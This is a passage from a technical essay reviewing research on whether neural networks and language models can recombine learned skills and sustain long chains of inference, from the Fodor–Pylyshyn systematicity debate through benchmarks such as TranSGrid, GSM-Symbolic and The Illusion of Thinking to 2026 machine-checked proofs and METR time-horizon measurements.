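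Goodale and Mascarenhas take their title from a final complaint, that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of systematicity and never denied that a network could behave systematically. In the four-sentence language, a network that stores all four sentences as a list passes any test, but the list doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four. On this view, even a perfect score in 2023 would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Woydt and colleagues, who also side with Fodor and Pylyshyn, give the experiment more credit. They grant that one systematic network would not contradict the 1988 argument, but say that a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would. Their reading seems better, because Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded a mechanism that produces only systematic minds. Metalearning is a candidate, but the 25 queries that the network never got right and the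 missing "repeat four times" are evidence that its 2023 form is not yet such a mechanism.

Whether much broader training would produce systematicity is a separate question. The 2023 network was tiny, saw only coloured circles, and had to answer without checking its guess against the examples. Woydt and colleagues think this last limitation is decisive. Large language models are trained on an enormous variety of text, some of which resembles an episode, with examples followed by a new case. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023, well below their human participants, but it is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current models.

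## Recombining known skills in larger models

Researchers have also trained networks on a much wider range of tasks than the 2023 metalearning network was trained on, or used reinforcement learning to train existing language models further. They then tested these networks on combinations of skills missing from the training. Some recombine their skills almost perfectly, and others score zero. Much of the difference depends on which combinations the training included.

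### The coverage condition

A network is likely to recombine its skills only if each one appeared in training in enough different combinations. This can take relatively few examples. Suppose an office performs four actions on four kinds of document, and the minutes a job takes are an amount for the action plus an amount for the document. A learner has seen the eight jobs whose times appear in this table.

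| | Letter | Recipe | Contract | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 35 | 40 | ? | ? |
| Shorten | ? | 30 | 80 | ? |
| Proofread | ? | ? | 70 | 25 |
| Format | 10 | ? | ? | 20 |

Translating a recipe takes 10 minutes longer than shortening one, so translating a contract must also take 10 minutes longer than shortening one, or 90 minutes in total. The learner can work out every other missing time in the same way, although it has seen each action and each document only twice. An office with 100 actions and 100 kinds of document would have 10,000 possible jobs, and the times for 200 of them would be enough to work out the rest. If each job were also for one of 100 clients, and each client added a fixed amount of time, there would be a million possible jobs, and about 300 well-chosen ones would be enough.

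Besides including every part, the training jobs must connect them, so that the parts don't split into groups that never appear together. Suppose the learner had seen translating and shortening only with letters and recipes, and proofreading and formatting only with contracts and poems. That is also eight jobs, with every part seen twice. But if the learner added five minutes to translating and shortening and took five off letters and recipes, its estimates for all eight training jobs would still be correct. Its estimate for translating a contract would rise by five minutes, and the training data could not show which estimate was right. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) proved for a broad class of tasks that no learner can be sure of generalising without this connection.

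The office learner already knows that the amounts add up. A network has to discover how the parts combine, which can take far more examples. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained a standard image-recognition network to name two attributes of a picture, such as colour and shape, and held back some pairs of attributes for the test. When each colour appeared with only one shape in training, four times as many pictures hardly helped, and accuracy on new pairs was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This is an extreme case, because if every red thing in training is a square, the network cannot tell whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape.

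Training on more of the possible pairs improved results, although adding more pictures had not. With between a quarter and three quarters of the pairs in training, the network got 60 to 80% of the new ones right, and with more than three quarters it passed 90% on most of the image sets. Uselis and colleagues also proved that two pairs per attribute are enough if the network's internal vector for "red square" is the sum of its vectors for "red" and "square". Their networks came close to meeting that condition only after training on most of the pairs.

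### Scaling up data and models

As the number of parts grows, a network may need to train on a smaller share of their possible combinations. Redhardt and colleagues tested this with families of artificial tasks built from a stock of modules, each of which is a set of network weights. Each task added up a few modules, say three out of 16, at various strengths to make a small network. The model in training received an input and a description of the modules in use, and had to reproduce the small network's outputs. It was a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, and its design did not keep the modules separate.

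When tasks combined three of 16 modules, models reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on combinations missing from training, where 1 means perfect prediction. This held for all six ways of describing the task, including a sentence in English and a handful of worked examples. The number of training tasks the models needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Larger models also did better if they had enough data, even though they have more room to memorise.

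Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation for this. A network that memorises every combination has to grow exponentially as tasks use more modules. They proved that a network that computes the combinations instead can work with a number of neurons proportional to the number of available modules. As the family of tasks grows, the general solution therefore becomes far smaller than the memorised one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The proof shows that such a network exists but does not guarantee that training will find it.

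Unsurprisingly, models generalised poorly if some module never appeared in training or if the modules appeared in separate groups. Performance did not suffer when a few modules appeared far more often than the rest, but it dropped noticeably when a few were rare, perhaps because a model can easily memorise the handful of cases in which a rare module occurs.

The experiments are also relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks lack representations with recurring parts. In the models that generalised, a linear readout of the internal activity could recover which modules were in use, with an R² between 0.90 and 0.99. In the models that failed, the deeper layers had lost this information, even when the input specified the modules. So ordinary networks can acquire something like recurring parts when they have the right training data.

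In these experiments the researchers chose the parts and could check the coverage. Nobody can do this for a commercial model's training data, because the true parts of ordinary text and photographs are unknown. Some counts do exist, and Uselis and colleagues report that LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

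Size alone may not make up for this. In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of experiments on visual reasoning, models with 1, 5 and 25 million weights did about equally well on unseen combinations after training on the same 100,000 examples. That is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that size helps only when there is enough data.

### Combinations that only look new

A test can make a network seem better at recombining skills than it is. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to a string of letters. The operations included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most common letter. They then tested the models on sequences of operations that were not in the training data. "Direct" models had to give the final result at once, while "step-by-step"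 models wrote down the result of each operation before starting the next.

Many of these sequences are equivalent. Sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same answer as taking the most common letter and then sorting. If one order is in training and the other is in the test, a model can treat the whole sequence as a function it already knows, without combining any skills. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. To measure its effect, they grouped sequences that gave the same output on at least 1% of 1,000 random strings, and varied how many groups the training and test sets shared. Direct models got at most 4% of answers right when the two sets shared no groups, and 70 to 80% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training.

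This kind of leak is easy to miss. When Pruthi and colleagues also tried counting two sequences as equivalent only if their outputs matched on 95% of the strings, the direct models scored 84% on a split that supposedly had no equivalents in common.

Some operations had no equivalents, because each replaced every letter with another according to a random table. On new sequences of these operations, direct models scored 0% at every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were close to perfect. Writing out the intermediate results turns an unfamiliar sequence into a series of single operations that the model has practised, so reasoning models mostly don't have this handicap. But poor coverage in training hurt step-by-step models too. Their accuracy fell steadily as the positions of the operations in the test diverged from those in training, for example when an operation that had never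 come first in training often did so in the test.

The same effect appears in larger pretrained models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of real programs. Training on some programs for a given function greatly improved the model's predictions for other programs for that function, but barely helped with functions absent from the fine-tuning. Replacing the functions' names with random strings made little difference. They caution that real programs differ in many ways, so equivalence may not be the only cause. They also tested mainly sequences of operations, and the result may not carry over to nested or branching ones.

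Another problem with testing large pretrained models is that they may have seen the supposedly new combinations in their training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoid this by giving models all 16 cases of a puzzle, in which each of four letters controls four squares of a grid, and asking for a program that generates the cases. The program can state the rule briefly or just list the answers, and they score it out of 100 for brevity and correctness. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row, but 0.7 when each letter controlled four scattered squares. In the second case, its programs still gave almost every answer correctly, but mostly by listing them. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

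### Practising skills separately or together

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning can reward it for single skills, which are easy to check, or for whole tasks that combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two using operations on common data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. In a single-skill problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting positions from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

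He et al. trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on single operations and another on composed problems. Both copies trained for the same number of steps and received a reward only for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

The copy that practised composed problems improved on both composed problems and single operations. The copy that practised single operations usually improved on those but gained little on composed problems, and when insertions and deletions alternated it did little or no better than the untrained model. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. The difference was largest on problems that require working along separate branches and merging the results. Every version was almost perfect at the single operations in these problems, but on the full problems the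 accuracy of the copy that had practised only single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew longer. The copy that had practised composed problems did much better, though its accuracy also declined sharply.

A composed problem contains several operations, so the second copy got more practice per problem. The extra practice probably explains little of the difference, because the two copies ended up about equally good at single operations.

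He and colleagues account for the asymmetry with an inequality:

P(failure on a composed task) ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single-skill training problems, and C is a coverage factor. For each situation that can arise in a composed task, consider the ratio of the number of times it is expected to come up per task to its share of the single-skill training. C is the largest of these ratios, and it is at least the number of steps. A model with a 2% error rate on single skills may therefore fail up to 40% of 20-step tasks, even when its training matches the situations in those tasks exactly. If a situation that arises once in every composed task made up one in 1,000 training examples, C would be at least 1,000, and a model with an error rate of 0.1% could in principle fail every task.

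Conversely, skill at composed tasks carries over to single-skill tasks, because the first step of a composed task is itself a single-skill problem. A model that usually finishes composed tasks must usually get that step right.

The copy trained on composed problems improved only modestly when a task needed a skill it had not practised, such as computing in several dimensions. He and colleagues scored only final answers, because asking for intermediate answers made the models less accurate. They worked almost entirely with data structures, but a small trial in which a model had to call one or several software tools showed the same asymmetry.

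Other experiments support the value of practising combinations. The researchers behind *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems into two-step problems, trained models on them by reinforcement learning, and tested the models on three-step problems. For models of four sizes, accuracy was higher than after the same kind of training on the original problems:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Trained on the original problems | Trained on two-step problems |
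|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The kind of feedback also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), models rewarded only for their final output handled new combinations better than models trained to reproduce a correct answer token by token. He et al. likewise found that a model trained to imitate worked solutions did well on problems of the length it had practised but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning worked better.

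### TranSGrid: when the parts interfere

In SCAN, "jump" and "walk" don't affect each other, and the command lists the actions to perform. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that such tests leave out much of what makes recombination hard. Their alternative, TranSGrid, shows a model two 6 × 6 boards of digits and asks for a sequence of moves that turns the first into the second. There are ten kinds of move:

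- shift a row one place left or right, with the digit at the end wrapping around;
- shift a column up or down in the same way;
- swap a row with the one above or below it;
- swap a column with the one to its left or right;
- rotate a 2 × 2 block a quarter turn clockwise or anticlockwise.

These give 86 distinct moves on one board when applied to different rows, columns and blocks. The order matters because a later move can shift or undo what an earlier one did. A program runs the model's sequence and accepts any sequence that produces the target board.

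Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch, with 0.96 to 88.43 million weights, on 30 million examples that used one to nine moves. They tested the models on two sets of 4,800 problems that used up to 12 moves. The ordinary held-out set came from the same random procedure as the training data. Problems in the TranSGrid set also included up to three short combinations of moves that largely cancel out. For example, rotating a block clockwise, rotating an overlapping block clockwise and then rotating the first block back changes only four squares, so comparing the boards before and after gives few clues to the three moves.

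The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its single best guess. Problems in the "hardest third" have 9 to 12 moves, and the last two columns show results on simplified versions of TranSGrid.

| Weights (millions) | Held-out set | TranSGrid | Hardest third | Moves kept apart | All but the last move supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25.8 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 23.2 | 32.7 |
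| 1.89 | 35.8 | 18.1 | 0.5 | 26.5 | 37.9 |
| 7.45 | 61.9 | 26.8 | 3.1 | 70.8 | 45.2 |
| 11.13 | 71.3 | 32.1 | 5.4 | 74.9 | 53.0 |
| 44.29 | 73.9 | 37.7 | 7.1 | 75.9 | 60.8 |
| 59.00 | 78.3 | 50.4 | 14.1 | 78.0 | 62.3 |
| 88.43 | 79.6 | 55.3 | 15.8 | 78.4 | 65.3 |

Many problems in the hardest third need more moves than any training example had, so the very low scores there partly reflect length. But length cannot explain the whole drop. The largest model solved 54.3% of problems that took five to eight moves, all within the training range. No model solved as many as 40% of the problems with two of the cancelling combinations, though only 10.8% of those problems exceeded the training length.

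In the simplified version that keeps the moves apart, each move acts on its own part of the board. The effect of each move is visible separately, so a model can work out the moves one at a time without knowing how they interact. On this version, the five larger models recovered to roughly their held-out scores or above. Qi and colleagues changed only the problems with nine moves or fewer and kept the number of problems at each length the same, so shorter answers cannot explain the recovery.

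The other simplified version supplies every move except the last. The model only has to work out the resulting board and find the final move, instead of searching about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences of up to nine moves. The recovery is weaker than Qi and colleagues suggest in their summary. On a single guess, the largest model rose only from 55.3% to 65.3%. It came close to its held-out score of 80.2% only when a problem counted as solved if any of its eight best guesses was right, which gave 78.4%. Removing the search helps a good deal, though the larger models gain more from removing the interference between moves.

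These results fit the coverage condition if training has to cover interactions between moves as well as the moves themselves. The models had seen every kind of move in millions of examples, but random sequences probably contain few of the cancelling combinations.

TranSGrid provides little evidence about frontier systems. Its models were small, were trained only on boards, and had to produce the answer without scratch work or a chance to test it. A current reasoning model with a code tool could write a program to search for the moves. Qi and colleagues did not give the test to people or pretrained language models, so it is unknown how far the performance of either would fall.

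### Models that split up their own tasks

A harness can greatly reduce a model's need to handle unfamiliar combinations by letting it break a task into pieces. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long input outside the model's context. The model writes code that cuts the input into slices, sends each slice to a fresh call of a language model, and combines the answers. For example, to count the spam messages in a huge archive, the model might write code that has a fresh call label each small batch and then adds up the labels. The same code works just as well for an archive 10 times the size. Each call receives only a short, familiar kind of input, a property that Zhang and colleagues call "locally in-distribution".

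They trained an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, with and without a harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short tasks, but less of its improvement carried over to the long ones. In the RLM, its scores on the long tasks closely followed its scores on the short ones. Some skills transferred between subjects. For example, after training to find documents with a similar writing style, the model in the RLM improved at a related search through mathematics problems.

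Zhang and colleagues then built RLM-27B by training a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on artificial tasks that required it to divide the work suitably. On eight difficult benchmarks with long inputs, the average score in the same harness rose from 46.1 to 58.5. They also chained four problems together, so that the model had to solve each one to see the next. RLM-27B solved 55.2% of the chains completely. After further training to hand the remaining problems to a fresh copy of the whole system, it solved 77.5%. Telling it to do so without the further training lowered the figure from 55.2% to 47.2%.

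It is debatable whether the network deserves credit for such a success. Fodor and Pylyshyn could argue that the code does the combining, since the network handles only small pieces while the interpreter stores the text, runs the loop and collects the results. These are the classical operations on symbols that they had in mind. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the harness as a symbolic layer on top of the model. The counterargument is that the model has to work out how to divide each task and write the program, because the software doesn't specify this. People also need pencil and paper for some problems, and Fodor and Pylyshyn did not count that against human reasoning.

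Changing one component at a time helps show whether the model or the software supplies the ability. On the eight benchmarks, the older 30-billion-weight model averaged 22.6 when it read the input directly and only 15.3 in the untrained RLM, while Qwen3.8-27B went from 30.5 to 46.1. The same software hurt one model and helped the other, so it does not supply the ability by itself, but Qwen3.8-27B could not have scored 46.1 without it. (Harnesses also change scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that a later section discusses.) The claim that a task is beyond neural networks should therefore be dropped if a model completes the task in a general-purpose harness. Testing what the network can combine within its own computation still requires running it without the harness.

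The gain from 46.1 to 58.5 came from new weights in unchanged software, so the network itself improved. It improved more at applying strategies than at inventing them, because another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had looked at examples of each benchmark, proposed a program for solving it and designed the practice tasks to fit. The worked solutions that RLM-27B learned from used those proposals as hints. Qwen3.8-27B gained 6.8 points instead of 12.4 when trained with reinforcement learning on the same practice tasks without hints. It gained 2.4 points with reinforcement learning on the short versions of the six earlier tasks, which were not designed around the benchmarks.

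## Long chains of inference and sensitivity to wording

Most of the combinations discussed so far needed fewer than 30 steps. A mathematical proof or a large program can need thousands, and one mistake can ruin the whole thing. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

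A checker can close most of that gap. Suppose a program inspects every step, catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct step, and makes the system retry whenever it finds an error. Only about 0.1% of steps then end in an undetected error, so the chance of a perfect run of 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, even though the system itself has not improved.

### What written steps add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰ if it answers without writing intermediate tokens first. These are problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. If the transformer first writes T intermediate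 tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Roughly speaking, each token stores the output of one gate for later tokens to read.

Working out the final order of five cards after a long list of rearrangements takes a long chain of inference, because each rearrangement acts on the result of the one before. Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task, on repeated squaring, on computing a circuit's output, and on modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel. On the three serial tasks, transformers that had to answer immediately needed great depth or failed. Those that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

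The theorem concerns what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and it does not guarantee that training will find them. Writing out steps lets a model do more serial computation, but each step can also introduce an error, and these errors can accumulate.

### Faith and Fate

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued that such errors might limit transformers in general. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew.

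They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, which covered most of the possible problems up to a certain size. It became almost perfect at new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. Training long past the point where accuracy levelled off, at a cost of $50,000, did not help. The problems it got right shared more partial computations with the training data than the ones it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of familiar problems and had not learned a procedure.

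Their theoretical argument goes further than the arithmetic above, because it allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance of a new error at each step, and let c be an upper limit on the chance that a system that has gone wrong gets back to a correct result at the next step. As the chain grows, the probability of being right falls towards a ceiling of

c / (c + ε).

Dziri and colleagues took c to be very small, since a wrong intermediate number rarely leads to the right answer by luck. If ε is 0.01, the ceiling is about 1% when c is 0.0001 but 90% when c is 0.09, no matter how long the chain is. The argument therefore depends on whether a system can notice and correct its mistakes, which the proof does not address. Dziri and colleagues recommended adding planning modules and methods that let a model revise its output.

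### GSM-Symbolic

Models can also fail on short problems when the wording changes. The questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, are public, so models may have been trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. They also wrote versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant remark. One question with an irrelevant remark gives the number of kiwis a boy picks on each of three days and mentions that five of Sunday's were smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five.

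The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

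Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and cannot reason logically. Their results from changing the names and numbers in questions are weak evidence for this. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that the statistical test treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, although it came from 100 questions. A score of 95% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point, but conceded that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

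The effect of irrelevant remarks is harder to dismiss. They lowered the accuracy of the models in the table by 15 to 57 points, and for some models the drop persisted when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much, but they did not test any children. A child might assume that a question mentions small kiwis for a reason, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to machines. Reasoning models were already less fragile, since o1-preview lost the least accuracy from irrelevant remarks and none from the two extra conditions.

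### The Illusion of Thinking

The most widely discussed doubts came from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving any actor with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

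Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, and in every puzzle accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at around 255 moves. Yet it could not solve a River Crossing problem that needs only 11. Near the sizes where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, though they were well within their token limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers suggested that the models might face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

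Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the test counted those cases as failures. At about 10 tokens per move, the full Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks would not fit in the models' 64,000-token limit, and one model had written that it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though Lawsen ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

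Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing problems with six or more pairs. They replied that the collapse begins at 100 to 200 moves, well within the output limit, and that the first wrong move comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This largely answers the objection about output length, because a model that stops early to save space should not make an illegal move so soon. They rejected the use of programs by comparing the test to a teacher setting an integral to be done by hand, who already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

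Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, while listing the moves shows that it can carry the method out. A person could easily do the first and still make mistakes in the second. A constant error rate per move can also look like a collapse as problems get longer. A system that gets one move in 150 wrong would complete 81% of 31-move problems, 18% of 255-move problems and 0.1% of 1,023-move problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% on the 255-move problem.

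However, a steady error rate does not fully explain these failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake within 50 moves with 12. In River Crossing, it usually failed at about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing. If so, unfamiliarity contributes to the failures, as in *Faith and Fate*, along with length.

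### A million steps without an error

Five months later, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, a model would need an error rate of about one in ten million moves to have a 90% chance of a perfect run. The team used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, whose error rate was on the order of one in a thousand.

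They gave each move to a fresh call of the model. The call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several calls voted on each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

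1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, each extra vote in the required margin divides the error rate by about 99, so the margin needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Giving each call several moves at once would have been much more expensive, because each added move lowers the chance that the call gets them all right.

Voting helps only if different calls make different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs, but in the full run two calls made errors on the same move more often than chance would predict. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

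The system made no mistakes, so a per-step error rate does not rule out long chains. The result does not show that the model could have planned the solution, because the prompt gave the strategy and somebody had already divided the task into single moves.

### The proofs of 2026

In research mathematics, the solver has to find both the strategy and the division into steps. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line, which tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge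 says that he first worked in an easier mathematical setting, then directed the search towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

Alpöge and Claude's proof is about 17 million lines long. At one mistake per million lines, it would contain about 17 mistakes, and no human reader could hope to find them all. They wrote it in Lean, which lets a computer check that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about.

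The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions for such proofs eight days earlier, and the Chinese site 凤凰网, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), reports how Lean's users answered them:

1. Is the statement right? Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which many experts had examined.
2. Does the code run? It needs about 100 GB of memory, and dozens of people ran it and obtained identical proof files.
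3. Has anyone slipped in a false assumption or altered a definition? Two separate tools compared the result with a fresh copy of the statement and found no difference.
4. Could Lean itself be faulty? Several independently written checkers examined the exported proof, a file of 61.6 GB. One accepted it after 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof within a day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, in which they express "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

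In September 2026 OpenAI had already proved that a smooth outside force can drive the speed of a fluid to infinity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026), and a computer checked it. In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved that the same can happen without any outside force, and their proof also has a version that a computer can check.

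These proofs are far longer chains of inference than anything in the tests of 2023 to 2025, so the claim that systems built on language models fail beyond a modest depth of inference is no longer tenable. But the proofs are poor evidence of how far a single model can get without help, because people chose the problems and in some cases steered the search, many agents could try different routes, and a checker ensured that no invalid step survived in the final proof.

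Software work gives a broader measure. The evaluation organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50% chance of failure per hour of human work, and a 27-hour horizon about 2.5%. On the same assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to about four hours.

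### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, that solutions are only a proxy for it, and that companies harm the subject by treating its great problems as a benchmark. The Riemann proof illustrates their concern. Alpöge released it only as source code, with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and it still lacks a complete explanation for human readers (Radar Digital, *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean*, 2026).

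The opposing view is that a correct proof is an achievement in itself. It settles a question that had been open for 167 years, other mathematicians can build on the theorem at once, and they can study the code for as long as it takes to extract the ideas.

The medallists worry about what people understand, which is separate from whether the machine reasons. A proof that nobody understands yet may still be sound reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues' example of the student concerns the solver's own understanding, which a correct answer alone cannot establish. A novel proof is much stronger evidence of that understanding than a list of Hanoi moves, because the solver had no known solution to copy.

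### Interference from earlier information

Working memory is the capacity to hold information briefly and work on it. Song and colleagues list several weaknesses in language models' working memory and the skills that support it. Models are far more prone than people to the interference mentioned earlier. If a long document gives a warehouse's stock and then revises the figure ten times, a model may report one of the earlier figures. Models also tend to stick with a learned pattern after the situation has changed, and they adapt poorly when switching quickly between tasks. Song and colleagues cite two proposed causes. The transformer's attention may spread too thinly over a complex input, and training to predict the next token may favour common continuations over careful ones.

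Splitting up the work can avoid the problem. Meyerson and colleagues' calls never saw the puzzle's history, so it could not interfere with the current position. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, describes the same arrangement as a way to stop errors from building up through the context. This works when a short description of the current state contains everything that matters, as in these puzzles. In a contract negotiation, the reasons for a clause may be 40 messages back, and a system that discards them may concede the clause. The direct comparison between people and models that Song and colleagues cite dates from 2025, so the gap may since have narrowed.

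### Rewording, and steps that nobody checks

Later models are much less sensitive to wording on simple logic. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on four wordings of each of the 256 forms of the syllogism, an argument whose two premises and conclusion relate three terms. The model had to decide whether the three statements could all be true together and explain why.

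| Terms used | Right answer | Right answer and right explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Two words joined together | 99.6% | 91.4% |
| Single letters | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Long random strings | 100.0% | 90.2% |

GPT-5's answers barely depend on the wording, but in every wording, 15 to 25 of its correct answers came with a wrong explanation. The smaller GPT-5-nano did worse. With ordinary words, it answered 97.7% of the questions correctly but gave both a correct answer and a correct explanation for only 62.5%. *Faith and Fate* had found a similar pattern in 2023. When a model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers contained at least one error in the written steps. In an earlier study of syllogisms, GPT-4o got both the answer and the explanation right 82.4% of the time at best.

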